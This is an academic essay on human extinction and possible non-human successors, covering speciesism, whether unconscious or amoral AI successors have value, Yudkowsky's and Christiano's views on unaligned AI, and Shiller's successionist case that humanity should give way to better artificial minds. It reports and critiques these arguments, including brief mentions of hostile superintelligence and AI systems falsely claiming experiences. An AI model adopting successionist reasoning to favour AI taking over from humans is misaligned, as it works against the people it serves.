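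The hard case is a last generation in which too few people want children. Most of us think that nobody may take a kidney from an unwilling donor, even if a patient will die without it. Forcing a woman through pregnancy is at least as grave, and no existing person's life depends on it. The whole future would be at stake, and not just one life, but if lost future lives could justify compulsion, they could justify it now, since every couple who stop at two children could have had a third. Frick could avoid this conclusion because his concern is humanity's survival, not its growth. He would still have to weigh that survival against the claims of a living woman who refuses, and it is hard to see how a duty owed to no one in particular could outweigh them. Narveson leaves the decision to the people who would produce the child, provided that they choose to have a happier one if they can. A duty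 to preserve intelligent life, rather than our species, would be easier to reconcile with this freedom, because people might be able to meet it by building minds instead of bearing children.

Creating new beings also places a burden on those already here. Gregory Kavka, whose essay McMahan reviews, argues that we shouldn't add to the population if we would then do less well by existing people, just as someone who has made one promise shouldn't make a second if they can keep only one. McMahan points out that this is in tension with Kavka's other claim, that there is value in creating additional happy people, since nobody thinks there is comparable value in making additional promises. Still, Kavka's conclusion seems right when the burden is serious, because existing people, unlike people we never create, can suffer from our neglect.

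What we owe to the living will often be enough to justify preventing extinction. A programme that lowered the chance of a plague killing all eight billion of us by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives on average, without counting anyone unborn. The duties lead to different conclusions about a project like a sealed refuge, where a thousand people could survive the plague and then repopulate the world. If the same money would cure 100,000 patients today, Jonas's imperative might favour the refuge, while a contractualist would struggle to explain to any of the patients why she must die for it. Governments pay for observatories and national parks that no one can claim as a right. They could pay for a refuge on the same basis, as long as they didn't take the money from hospitals.

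## May we prefer that the survivors be human?

Suppose that a government could fill a refuge with either a thousand people or a thousand conscious machines, which would carry on our sciences and arts just as well and enjoy their lives just as much. Most of us would probably choose the people, and would think it odd to toss a coin. Since the two groups would be equal in these respects, we could defend our choice only by saying that the people were human. Critics call this preference speciesism, by analogy with racism, and think it no easier to justify.

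### Important to whom?

Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, defends the preference for humans. He denies that there is any cosmic test of importance for us to pass or fail. Humans are more important to us, which is unsurprising since we are the ones discussing the question. His critics tend to assume that anyone who puts humans first must think that humans matter more from the point of view of the universe. People used to think so. Renaissance writers in the tradition of Petrarch celebrated the excellence of man, and Luther, who thought man wretched, still believed that God cared intensely about his fate. Williams suspects that even Bertrand Russell, who wrote gloomily about our tiny planet, was applying a cosmic test and finding that we had failed it.

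Critics can still say that a preference with no reason behind it is a prejudice, since a racist also favours people because they are "one of us". Williams replies that racists have rarely stopped there. When asked to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they mistreated. Those who favour humans don't usually look for further reasons of this kind. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking what they can do. Williams admits that this difference doesn't clear us of prejudice, since a critic could say that a prejudice nobody can even argue for must be very deep.

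Williams does better when he asks what the critics would put in place of humanity. The philosopher Peter Singer, his main target, thinks killing a person is especially serious because of capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, not because of her species. Williams asks why those capacities should matter. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters too, since we also value that. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument again depends on the cosmic point of view.

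The bioethicist Julian Savulescu rejects this choice. He thinks we have reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whatever we happen to value, and that this doesn't require the universe to care. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) sets out his criticisms and replies that if there are reasons of this kind, one of them could be a reason for humans to care about humanity. That seems right, so the general dispute about where reasons come from doesn't favour either side. But it also means that Williams hasn't shown that the preference is a good one, only that its critics' view has no firmer basis.

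### The well-meaning aliens

Williams then imagines that intelligent aliens arrive on Earth. If they have come to kill us, as in the film *Independence Day*, he thinks the ethical question is easy and we should defend ourselves. The question is harder if they are kind, reasonable and much more experienced than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity".

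In the last version of the story, the aliens know our history well and conclude that our prejudices are incurable. Things will never improve in this part of the universe, they decide, until they have removed us. One can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to our species, and other humans would understand the appeal.
2. So loyalty to our species is an ethical idea that we already have. We seldom need to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.
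3. People who reject this loyalty must judge the aliens' plans by principles that they and the aliens share.
4. Those principles might favour alien rule, or even our removal.
5. If the critics of speciesism then hesitated, they couldn't be sure that their hesitation was not one more human prejudice.

Williams says that only one question would then remain: "Which side are you on?"

The first two steps show that loyalty to humanity makes sense, but not that it is admirable. Williams compares it to the loyalty of a Basque separatist, and he knows that such loyalties have often come with lies and violence. The remaining steps are meant to make his opponents uncomfortable, but they did not trouble Singer, who answered, as Grau reports, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find our removal necessary to prevent much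 greater injustice and misery, but he held that if it really were necessary, we should accept the verdict. Savulescu said that humans could resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether morality would permit resistance.

A critic of speciesism needn't choose between these answers, because she can say that nobody may kill eight billion people who want to live, whatever good would come of it. She would say the same if the aliens wanted to remove some third species, or if we wanted to remove the aliens. She can also resent alien government for the same reason colonised peoples have resented human governments, without supposing that humans matter more. Williams's story is a serious problem for utilitarians, but much less of one for people who believe in rights.

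To test loyalty by itself, we need a case in which nobody violates anyone's rights. Suppose two ships are sinking, one with ten humans aboard and the other with ten equally likeable aliens, and a human captain can reach only one. Many of us would let her choose the humans. We would presumably also let an alien captain choose the aliens, and neither captain would have to believe that her own kind was worth more. The human captain's choice would be much harder to defend if there were ten thousand aliens. So loyalty to our species may permit us to favour humans within limits, but it doesn't show that the world goes better if the survivors are human.

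### Do we favour humans or persons?

In *Animal Liberation*, Singer argued that we discount the interests of other animals merely because they aren't human. He proposed that we give equal consideration to similar interests, so that a given amount of pain counts the same whoever feels it. Kagan long found this charge of speciesism compelling, but in *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (2015) he came to doubt that most of us are guilty of it. Hardly anyone thinks Superman's interests would count for less because he isn't human. This suggests that we favour persons, beings who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational, and that we favour humans because they are usually persons.

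Personhood doesn't explain why most people care more about a human being with a severe cognitive impairment than about an animal with similar mental capacities, since neither is a person in this sense. Kagan suggests that the human has a higher status because she could have been a person if her early development had gone differently, whereas the animal could not. He calls this view modal personism, but isn't confident that anyone can defend it adequately.

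In *On ‘Modal Personism’*, McMahan thinks that modal personism is the best defence so far of the moral significance of being human, but he remains unconvinced. Kagan's definition covers only beings who can no longer become persons, so it includes a baby born without most of its brain but not a healthy newborn. Kagan can say that the healthy baby's greater mental capacities make up for this, but McMahan finds it strange that a lost possibility should count for more than one that is still open. If we extend the definition to everyone who could still become a person, it may include dogs. Scientists might one day insert genes that enlarged a dog's brain over several years until the same dog was a person. Modal personism would then no longer give special significance to being human.

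Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, replies that Kagan has misconstrued both his argument and the principle of equal consideration. A follower of Singer could add that favouring persons is suspicious too, at least where pain is concerned, since being able to reason doesn't make a toothache worse. But Director (2020), in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, agrees with Kagan that someone can endorse speciesism without being prejudiced, though he argues for this differently.

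Singer and Kagan agree that conscious machines able to reason about their own futures would be persons, as would McMahan's dog, and that they would not rank below us for not being human. For the question of successors, this agreement matters more than their dispute. If we really favour persons, we have no reason to put humans in the refuge rather than such machines. But the choice of the refuge also suggests that Kagan's description of us is incomplete. Superman is a poor test because he looks and lives like a human. Williams imagines benevolent aliens who would like to live quite closely with us, but whose faces seethe with what look like worms. Many people who would welcome Superman might reject these aliens because of their species, and so turn out to be speciesists.

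### No better than extinction?

Finneron-Burns draws on Williams to defend including human bodies in her definition of humanity. She says that whether humans or robots wrote symphonies would make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but that it may matter to us. Williams would say that the cosmos has no view either way. She concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct.

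If she means that humanity would be over in both cases, this follows from her definition. But if she also means that we have no reason to prefer a planet of happy, inquisitive machines to a dead one, that doesn't follow from anything in Williams. A mother who would save her daughter before a stranger's child can still think it better for the stranger's child to live than for both to drown. Williams thinks we have reason to extend our sympathies to other animals, and that doing so is part of being humane. Someone who shares his outlook could be bitterly disappointed that no humans had survived and still be glad that somebody had.

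Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, objects that we need a sufficiently strong account of why kinship should matter before we let it guide our choice of policies. Williams could answer that justification has to stop somewhere, and that kinship is as good a place as any. This seems a fair defence of the captain who saves the ten humans, but it is much less persuasive as a defence of letting conscious machines perish when saving them would require no sacrifice from any human.

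### One's own kind

In 2025 the AI researcher Nina Panickssery argued against handing the world over to AI, without relying on any theory of what is valuable. She concedes that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar qualities. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks that people who would welcome our replacement by superior machines are asking for much the same thing.

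Panickssery accepts humans changing very gradually, provided that each generation comes from the previous one and endorses the next, as when our ape ancestors slowly became human. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She thinks it might even be acceptable for uploaded humans to evolve inside a fast simulation, if the uploads really were the people they came from and every generation in between lived a full life. If our extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor.

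An inborn preference isn't necessarily one we should act on. Many of us also have an inborn wish to hurt people who oppose us, and we are better off restraining it. Panickssery could say that love for one's own kind is different because people endorse it when they think about it calmly, and because it needn't harm anyone. But if humans and machines wanted the same planet, acting on that love could harm the machines a great deal, and they might be just as fond of their own kind.

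Panickssery expects other people to want the freedom to prefer their own families, as she does, rather than to prefer hers. She also expects them to join her in protecting our species, because most people want it to have descendants. This gives humans a good reason to refuse to be replaced, but it doesn't give an impartial observer any reason to think that the llamas' planet is worse than the chimpanzees'.

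Much of what is disturbing about the llamas is that they coerced the chimpanzees. It would have been just as wrong for some unusually clever chimpanzees to sterilise all the others. To see what attachment to one's own kind adds, we have to imagine instead that the chimpanzees freely stop having young and leave the planet to the llamas. A chimpanzee could still be sorry about this on behalf of chimpanzees, but it is less clear that she would have any reason to prevent it.

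### Saving humans and creating them

Partiality is easiest to understand when the people we favour already exist. The captain can see the ten humans in the water, and Panickssery's relatives are alive. But the survivors we hope for in a thousand years don't exist yet, and neither do their rivals. Savulescu, quoted by Grau, says that we might have reason to "save or create" vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line. Saving and creating raise different questions, because a human you never create can't complain, unlike a neighbour you leave to drown.

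Suppose that being partial to humans means giving their well-being double weight. A human life contains 60 units of well-being and a machine's life contains 100, so with the extra weight the human counts for 120. If both exist and we can save only one, we should save the human. If neither exists, the answer depends on whether we have any reason to create happy beings in the first place:

- On the total view, we do, and the extra weight tips the balance towards creating the human, by 120 to 100. But if the same resources would support two machines, they win by 200 to 120.
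- If Narveson is right that we should be neutral about making happy people, the happiness of either life gives us no reason to create it. Doubling a reason that doesn't exist still leaves us without one.

So partiality towards individuals can strengthen a reason to create humans, but it can't supply that reason.

Loyalty to a group is different from partiality to individuals. A Basque who hopes that there will still be Basques in 2200 isn't partial to any of those future people, since she doesn't know who they will be. She is loyal to a people that exists now and can continue only by gaining new members. Similarly, a person who is loyal to humanity has a reason to want new humans and not just new minds, even though neither exist yet. Williams describes this kind of loyalty, and it resembles Cohen's bias in favour of keeping particular valuable things.

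But this reason is weaker than the reason to save someone from drowning. A Basque couple who adopt a child from Peru instead of having one of their own do not wrong the Basque people, even if some of their neighbours are disappointed. The reason also does not count against creating machines as long as enough humans continue alongside them. It applies with full force only when we must choose between the two, and even then it would be hard to use against a generation that had lost its attachment to the species and preferred to build machines.

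### Who are "we"?

Everyone in this dispute uses the word "us", and Sauchelli asks what it refers to. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, while on the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self that the organism supports. The two views have different implications if surgeons move your brain into another body. Many people think you would go with your brain, which suggests you are not the organism left behind. McMahan holds the related view that we are embodied minds and can't exist without the capacity for consciousness.

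Sauchelli also considers a looser animalism that counts organisms of later species if they have the right connection to ours. He divides psychological theories according to whether minds like ours need living tissue. On these theories, the following successors would or would not be some of us:

| Successor | Human organisms | Organisms of our species or its proper heirs | Minds that need living tissue | Minds that could run on anything suitable |
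|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species evolved from us | No | Yes | Yes, if their minds are like ours | Yes, if their minds are like ours |
| Human brains in artificial bodies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uploads | No | No | No | Yes, if the mind continues |
| Non-biological artificial minds | No | No | No | Perhaps, if they have the features essential to us |

The second row comes from a case where the environment becomes so bad that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their brains or nervous systems. Even the looser animalist has to call this our extinction. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree and should therefore adopt a psychological theory. They would then have to admit that some machines might be among "us". Sauchelli doubts that machines could be, because he isn't convinced that consciousness of our kind can exist in digital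 form, but he adds that they could deserve moral recognition without being some of us.

If the psychological approach is correct, it matters most for uploads. If your sister's upload is your sister, your love for her gives you the same reason to protect the upload as it gave you to protect her before. Likewise, a person who cared about all living humans would have reason to care about all their uploads, and neither reason depends on loyalty to a species.

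The psychological approach gives us less reason to count a machine as one of us if no human became that machine. Even if I am fundamentally a mind, it doesn't follow that I should be loyal to minds in general, any more than a Basque who is fundamentally an organism must be loyal to all organisms. Williams's aliens have minds too, but that wouldn't help us decide whether to resist them. So the approach removes one reason for drawing the boundary of "us" around our species, but it doesn't tell us where else to draw it.

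A better guide may be a case that Savulescu uses against Williams, in which we discover that half of the human population is made of silicon rather than carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and Savulescu concludes that species can't matter to us. Grau thinks the case shows instead that "human", as we use the word in ethics, is an everyday idea rather than a biological classification, so we would still call these people human. It surely helps that they would have been our neighbours, colleagues and friends all along. Conscious machines that had lived among us for generations might come to belong to "us" in the same way. The machines waiting outside the refuge would have a weaker claim to belong if engineers had switched them on last week.

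## What must a non-human successor be like for its survival to have value?

Suppose the refuge fails and the last humans die, but the machines outside survive. Even someone who would have filled the refuge with people might be glad that the machines survived, depending on what they are like. Conscious machines that enjoyed their lives, treated one another well and were curious about the world would be an easy case. Successors with only some of these features are harder to judge. The AI commentator Daniel Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for a machine good enough to take over from us, but a successor could fall well short of that standard and still be better than no successor.

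### A society with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an economy in which competition gradually replaces whole minds with modules that each do one job very efficiently. If consciousness adds nothing to output, it may disappear. The resulting society would be full of technological marvels, some more intelligent than anything now on Earth, but nobody would be there to benefit. Bostrom compares it to a Disneyland without children. In Torres's terms, our replacement by such a society would be a normative extinction.

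The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a similar case in *Value is Fragile*, in which a machine makes genuine discoveries but nobody enjoys them. He admits that consciousness still confuses him and that he isn't sure such a machine is possible. But he thinks a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be".

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) are more hopeful in *Human Extinction and AI*. They regard sentient beings as the main source of value in the universe, but argue that robots without consciousness would preserve part of what our extinction would otherwise destroy. The robots could keep studying the world, probably better than we do, and behave well towards one another. They could also try to restart life from simple chemicals, or speed up the evolution of any remaining organisms, until there were beings like us again.

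This last reason is the strongest, but it makes the robots valuable only as a means to something else. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (Erler 2024) examines whether their existence could also be good in itself. On many theories, a life can go well because of knowledge, virtue, relationships or satisfied desires, not only pleasure. If any state that functions as a belief or desire is one, an unconscious machine could have all these goods. A person whose memories and character were transferred to such a machine might even survive human extinction, though she would never feel anything again.

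Erler finds this coherent but unconvincing. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, brilliant at chess or the piano but unaware of playing. He then imagines a world where programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, keep advancing science, morality and culture with no conscious observer.

Discoveries that nobody enjoys seem to have too little value, if any, to justify much effort to secure them. A defender of the robots could object that the sleepwalker example shows only what we want for ourselves, and that such discoveries might still be worth something. The philosopher G. E. Moore once argued that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if no one could ever see either, but he later came to think that nothing is good in itself unless it involves some consciousness.

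### Will artificial minds be conscious?

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and told participants to consider only systems that could fare well or badly at least roughly as much as a typical human can.

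The first question was how likely it is that digital minds are possible in principle, and the median answer was 90%. The median probability that anyone or anything will ever create one was 73%. Participants also gave probabilities for particular dates:

| Digital minds exist by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Many participants lowered their later estimates because a catastrophe might stop us from ever building such a mind. The median estimate for 2040 also varied by group: about 50% among the AI specialists and the digital-minds researchers, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important.

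Even if the estimates are right, they only concern whether at least one conscious computer system will exist. To decide whether to welcome a successor, we need to know whether the particular machines that outlive us will be conscious, and asking them may not help. Participants' median estimate was that 14% of socially interactive AI systems would claim experiences they did not have. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss testing machines for consciousness by asking them about reincarnation and leaving one's body, on the theory that only a conscious being would make sense of these ideas, but they note that advanced language models could easily pass.

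Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, although they expected the first digital minds to be based on machine learning. So uploads may be a safer choice of successor than minds built from scratch. But even someone who was 80% sure that her successors would be conscious would have to accept a 20% chance that they would not be, which would leave the world like Bostrom's empty park.

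### Misery and joylessness

Conscious successors could have miserable lives. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to rate the overall welfare of digital minds ten years after its creation. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, but a fifth of respondents expected welfare to be negative overall.

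Some reasons for pessimism about the welfare of digital minds would no longer apply after human extinction. Human owners might treat digital minds as tools, give them dull work or refuse them legal protection, but a successor would have no human owners. Other reasons would remain, such as the possibility that training a mind by reward and punishment makes it suffer. However, digital minds might be able to alter their own feelings, so a miserable successor could perhaps end its own suffering.

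A successor could also make itself content with anything. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that feels as if it had made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but has done none of these things. Most of us would say that this life lacks the discovery, the lover and the friend, but a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure makes a life good, must say that it lacks nothing.

Hedonism is less plausible when applied to successors who are conscious but feel neither pleasure nor pain. They might see colours, follow arguments, keep promises and want to get things right, all without enjoyment. If one of them died halfway through a proof she had worked on for a century, a hedonist would have to say that her death was no loss to her, which is hard to believe. Well-being probably matters to whether a successor is worth having, but it needn't consist only of pleasant feelings.

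### Does a successor need morals?

Creatures could be contented and clever enough to build telescopes, yet have no idea that anyone could owe anything to anyone else. Like newborn babies, they would have moral status without moral agency, so their happiness would still count.

Their lack of morals would matter more to others. If these creatures found a use for weaker animals, they might treat those animals as badly as we treat chickens, and no argument could shame them into stopping. Greater ability would not solve the problem. Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, borrows an example from the bioethicist Allen Buchanan and colleagues about a woman called Cynthia, who has the empathy and emotional intelligence to be an excellent social worker but uses them to sell nonexistent properties to vulnerable retirees.

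Lavazza and Vilaça think that good behaviour would have value even in robots with no inner moral motives. They describe a robot that helps a child by giving up a component it needs, and suggest that such robots would be moral agents of their own kind, with a value between that of a useful tool and that of a sentient being. But an electrical fuse also protects a house by burning out, and nobody admires it for that. The robot can respond to many more kinds of danger than a fuse can, but if nothing matters to the robot, it makes no sacrifice, and its good behaviour seems valuable only to those who benefit from it.

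### Robots in reserve

Lavazza and Vilaça propose these robots as a fallback in case humanity can't be saved. They have in mind slow threats, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, because a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to act unless the robots were ready. Some robots would each copy a particular person, learning her posture, voice, tastes and affections by observing her, and receiving her memories as stories, images, sounds and smells. Others would combine an average human psychology with chosen traits.

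Since nobody could build copies of billions of people, someone would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to favour the young, exclude criminals, or choose artists for the richness of their inner lives. They doubt that a society of copied saints would do well, because living together sometimes takes toughness as well as kindness.

Lavazza and Vilaça would have a machine-learning algorithm select the traits most likely to help the robots flourish. Experts would train it on human achievements and on general aims such as non-violence. Because data and designers can be biased, people would have to be able to understand how the algorithm works, and it must not discriminate unfairly. Lavazza and Vilaça still expect it to do better than national delegations with rival religions and interests. People could vote to let it decide, although nobody would be left to correct a bad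 choice.

An algorithm might well determine which traits go with peaceful, inventive or devout societies, but not which of these societies we ought to want unless someone has given it a standard. The delegations would therefore have the same quarrel over which standard to give it. If they chose an aim as vague as "flourishing", they would only leave the experts to settle the quarrel in private.

Erler wonders whether the money would do more good if we spent it on preventing extinction, but accepts that some insurance is sensible because prevention may fail. He points out that the policy would be of little use against a hostile superintelligence, because any network of robots strong enough to stop it from interfering with our successors could presumably have stopped it from killing us.

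Erler mainly recommends aiming for conscious robots. Their value would be much less doubtful, and if people could survive as such robots, humanity might end without the death of the individuals who made it up, which he calls a "benign" form of extinction. To build such robots, engineers would have to learn how to produce consciousness and how to tell when they had succeeded.

### Is value fragile?

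Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He includes our "metamorals", roughly the standards by which we criticise and improve our morals. He isn't asking for successors who resemble us. He would be delighted by a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't share and life stories he couldn't follow, but he thinks we will get one only if they inherit enough from us. One can set out his argument in four steps:

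1. Human values have many parts, and the loss of certain single parts would make the future nearly worthless even if all the others survived.
2. These parts are products of our particular evolutionary history, and most possible minds would lack them.
3. A mind that lacks one of them has no reason to acquire it.
4. So if we let go of the future without passing on our values, it will almost certainly be worth very little.

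His best-known illustration of the first step is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one superb experience and replay it forever. However powerful it was, the mind would not see this as a mistake, because by its own standards it wouldn't be one. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would choose whatever produces the most paperclips, and would change its goal only if that produced more. Intelligence would not require boredom either. An efficient machine would explore for as long as exploring was likely to be worthwhile, and then stick with the best option it had found.

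The third step seems right. The first is more open to dispute, because it depends on what we think is valuable. On the total view, a superb experience repeated a trillion times is a trillion times as good as one, so losing boredom would make the future little or no worse. To reach his verdict on this case, Yudkowsky must also assume that variety matters enormously. He also says that only some losses would be fatal, but he doesn't say how many of our values this applies to.

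He has elsewhere called sympathy, boredom and consciousness perhaps the most important human qualities, and said that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved these three. If so, a successor might need to share only a few of our values, not inherit them in detail. He thought it fairly likely that evolved aliens would feel something like pleasure and pain, and less likely that they would share our taste for novelty. He was more pessimistic on both counts about an AI that had come to maximise paperclips, for example through careless programming.

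### When would an unaligned AI be a good successor?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want it to do. An unaligned AI can still be a good successor, just as parents can be glad to leave behind a daughter who ignores their plans for her. In 2018 Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors. He thought this might be the most important question in moral philosophy at the time, because most moral questions can wait, but people may need to answer this one before they build such machines.

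*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes Christiano rejecting the common intuition that "we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do". He says people who feel this way are thinking of children, but an AI could equally resemble a corporation, and it isn't obvious that an automated company spreading through the galaxy in pursuit of profit would be worth having. He also thinks what an AI wants matters much more than what it feels. If we wouldn't be glad for it to get what it wants, we shouldn't expect it to produce much of value by accident.

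Christiano bases his positive suggestion on the golden rule. Suppose we could simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until a civilisation appeared. Shortly before its members reached our level of technology, we could show them the real world and hand it over to them. Christiano admits that this is an implausible way to build an AI, but he uses it to describe a test. Before handing over the world, we could check whether they would, in our position, give control to a simulated civilisation rather than run a serious risk of extinction. If they would, we would be treating them as we would want others to treat us.

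The test needs refining, because a civilisation that would hand its world to anyone who asked might hand it to brutes. We should look for one that checks its own successors first, but then our judgement of them depends on their judgement of their successors, and so on. The simulated people might also realise they were being tested and behave accordingly. And if their world was detailed enough to contain conscious people, rerunning evolution would probably recreate hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering.

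Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that some successors would be worthless and that what a successor values is crucial. They differ over how much a successor has to share with us and how easily it could come to share it, even if, as a follower of Yudkowsky could say, Christiano's civilisation passes only because it shares our ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky thinks good values are such a small fraction of possible values that a mind will almost certainly lack them unless someone designs it to have them. Christiano's test makes sense only if creatures who evolve and live together have a fair chance of arriving at enough of the right values without learning them from us.

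*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* questions a different assumption, that an AI's aims would be random or alien without extraordinary efforts. It suggests that people dismiss unaligned AI largely because they picture a paperclip maximiser. This criticism has some merit, since engineers don't choose minds at random, and a machine that learns from human writing will at least encounter human values. But it may understand those values without adopting them.

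### Goods beyond our understanding

Yudkowsky's incomprehensible galaxy raises the question of how we could have reason to want what we can't understand. Bostrom has argued that posthumans, beings with capacities far beyond ours, might enjoy goods we can't yet appreciate. Vaccari objects that something unknown can't be a reason. A woman who has never been kite-surfing can sensibly decide to try it, because she knows she likes flying and taking risks. She would have no such reason to accept an invitation to do something nobody could describe. Vaccari adds that a posthuman future would result from countless choices by people with different values, so we can't predict which goods it would contain.

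Bostrom's defence draws on David Lewis's theory that, roughly, something is a value for us if we would value it once we were fully acquainted with it. A man who has never heard Bach's Mass in B Minor may already have it among his musical values, because he would love it if he heard it. Posthuman goods could be among our values in the same way. Vaccari replies with an example from Nicholas Agar. Posthumans with a keen sense of smell might treat the scent of dog excrement as a fine pleasure, but that gives us no reason to want our children to love it.

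The example is a good reason not to assume that we already value everything posthumans might enjoy, but it doesn't show that their enjoyment would be worthless. Dogs take a keen interest in such smells, and we can be happy for them without sharing that interest.

Vaccari is right that the mere possibility of goods we can't understand can't count in a successor's favour, since there may also be evils we can't understand. But we can have evidence that something is good without understanding what is good about it. A man deaf from birth has some evidence that music is worthwhile when he sees his friends cross town in the rain to hear a string quartet. Similarly, if successors kept returning to an activity that baffled us, taught it to their young and gave up other pleasures for it, we would have some reason to think it worthwhile. We could get such evidence only once the successors existed, so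 it can give us a reason to preserve them but hardly a reason to create them.

### Three incomplete successors

The table compares three kinds of successor. The first are happy and clever but have no moral sense. The second are conscious and moral but feel neither pleasure nor pain. The third are as intelligent as the others but have no experiences. Each row represents one view of what is valuable for its own sake, so the table leaves out any use a successor might have, such as looking after animals or restarting sentient life.

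| What has value | Happy but amoral | Moral but joyless | Intelligent but unconscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure without pain | Yes | No | No |
| Getting what one wants | Yes, if they get it | Yes, if they get it | Only if an unconscious being can want things |
| A mixture of pleasure, knowledge, friendship and virtue | Yes, but without virtue | Yes, but without pleasure | Doubtful, since nobody is aware of the knowledge |
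| The capacities Frick values in humanity | In part, since they can't respond to moral reasons | Yes, for the most part | Only if these capacities can exist without consciousness |
| The ability to bear responsibility, which Jonas values | No | Yes, if they have something at stake in their own lives | No, if nothing can matter to them |
| The full range of human values, as Yudkowsky sees it | Very little, if sympathy is essential | Very little, if enjoyment is essential | Almost none |

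## Should humanity make way for better successors?

A successor might have none of these shortcomings. Suppose engineers learn to build minds that are conscious, happy, kind and curious, and that live much better lives than we do. These minds would need energy, land and materials that we need too. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that "the good and decent thing" for our species would then be to replace itself. This is a form of successionism, the view that AI should, or may rightly, take over from humanity. Other successionists are better known, but few have explained their reasons as carefully as Shiller.

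### Shiller's argument

Shiller takes two things for granted. One is that we shall be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, happiness, creativity and the ability to fall in love. The other is that it will be fairly easy to leave out our faults. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy, so we age, want things we can't have, and treat each other cruelly. Engineers would have no reason to copy any of this. One can set out the whole argument like this:

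1. We shall be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives and who make more efficient use of resources.
2. Resources are finite, so whatever sustains humans could sustain such beings instead.
3. When a fairly small sacrifice by us would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if different beings will exist as a result.
4. A gradual and comfortable extinction would cost us comparatively little.
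5. So, once we can create such beings, we should bring our species to an end and devote its resources to them.

The third step is Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle. It resembles Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu had in mind parents who use medicine to avoid passing on harmful traits. Shiller sees no reason to limit the choice to biological children. He prefers his principle because it counts the benefits to every later generation, which could be enormous if the successors' utopia lasted.

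Shiller's conclusion is milder than it sounds. He excludes forcing replacement on anyone, and he isn't asking anyone to commit suicide. Humans could have artificial progeny instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He also leaves open whether we would be obligated to do this. People may have a right to decide what kind of children to have, and humanity might do nothing wrong by carrying on as before.

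### From not harming to helping

Shiller derives the Future Beneficence Principle from a principle that is easier to accept, that we should not make ourselves better off when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice changes who will exist. Despite the non-identity problem, most people would condemn a generation that grew rich by burning coal and left later people a ruined planet. Shiller argues that anyone who agrees will struggle to explain why we needn't also make small sacrifices that would greatly benefit future generations.

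The natural explanation is that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Shiller is suspicious of this distinction in general, and he thinks it fails when our choices determine who exists. Burning the coal doesn't lower the well-being of a girl who will be born only if we burn it. A duty not to harm future generations must then be a duty not to choose the worse of two possible futures, which is hard to distinguish from a duty to choose the better one. He adds that almost any important policy will do both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, we could adopt hardly any.

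Narveson's view does less to avoid the conclusion that humanity should make way for better successors than one might expect, since he thinks that people who have a child should have a happier one if they can. That seems to apply to someone who wants a child and could have a blissful artificial one.

A better reply is that we owe later generations a good life, not the best possible one. On this view, the coal burners fail in their duty but parents who have ordinary, healthy children do not. The view has trouble with Parfit's Clare, however. If she conceives now, her child will have a good life and live to forty, yet most of us think she should wait two months and have a child who would live to eighty. Anyone who rejects Shiller's principle therefore has to explain why it would be wrong for Clare not to wait. They might say that waiting two months is a very small sacrifice for her, while giving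 up human children altogether would be a large one.

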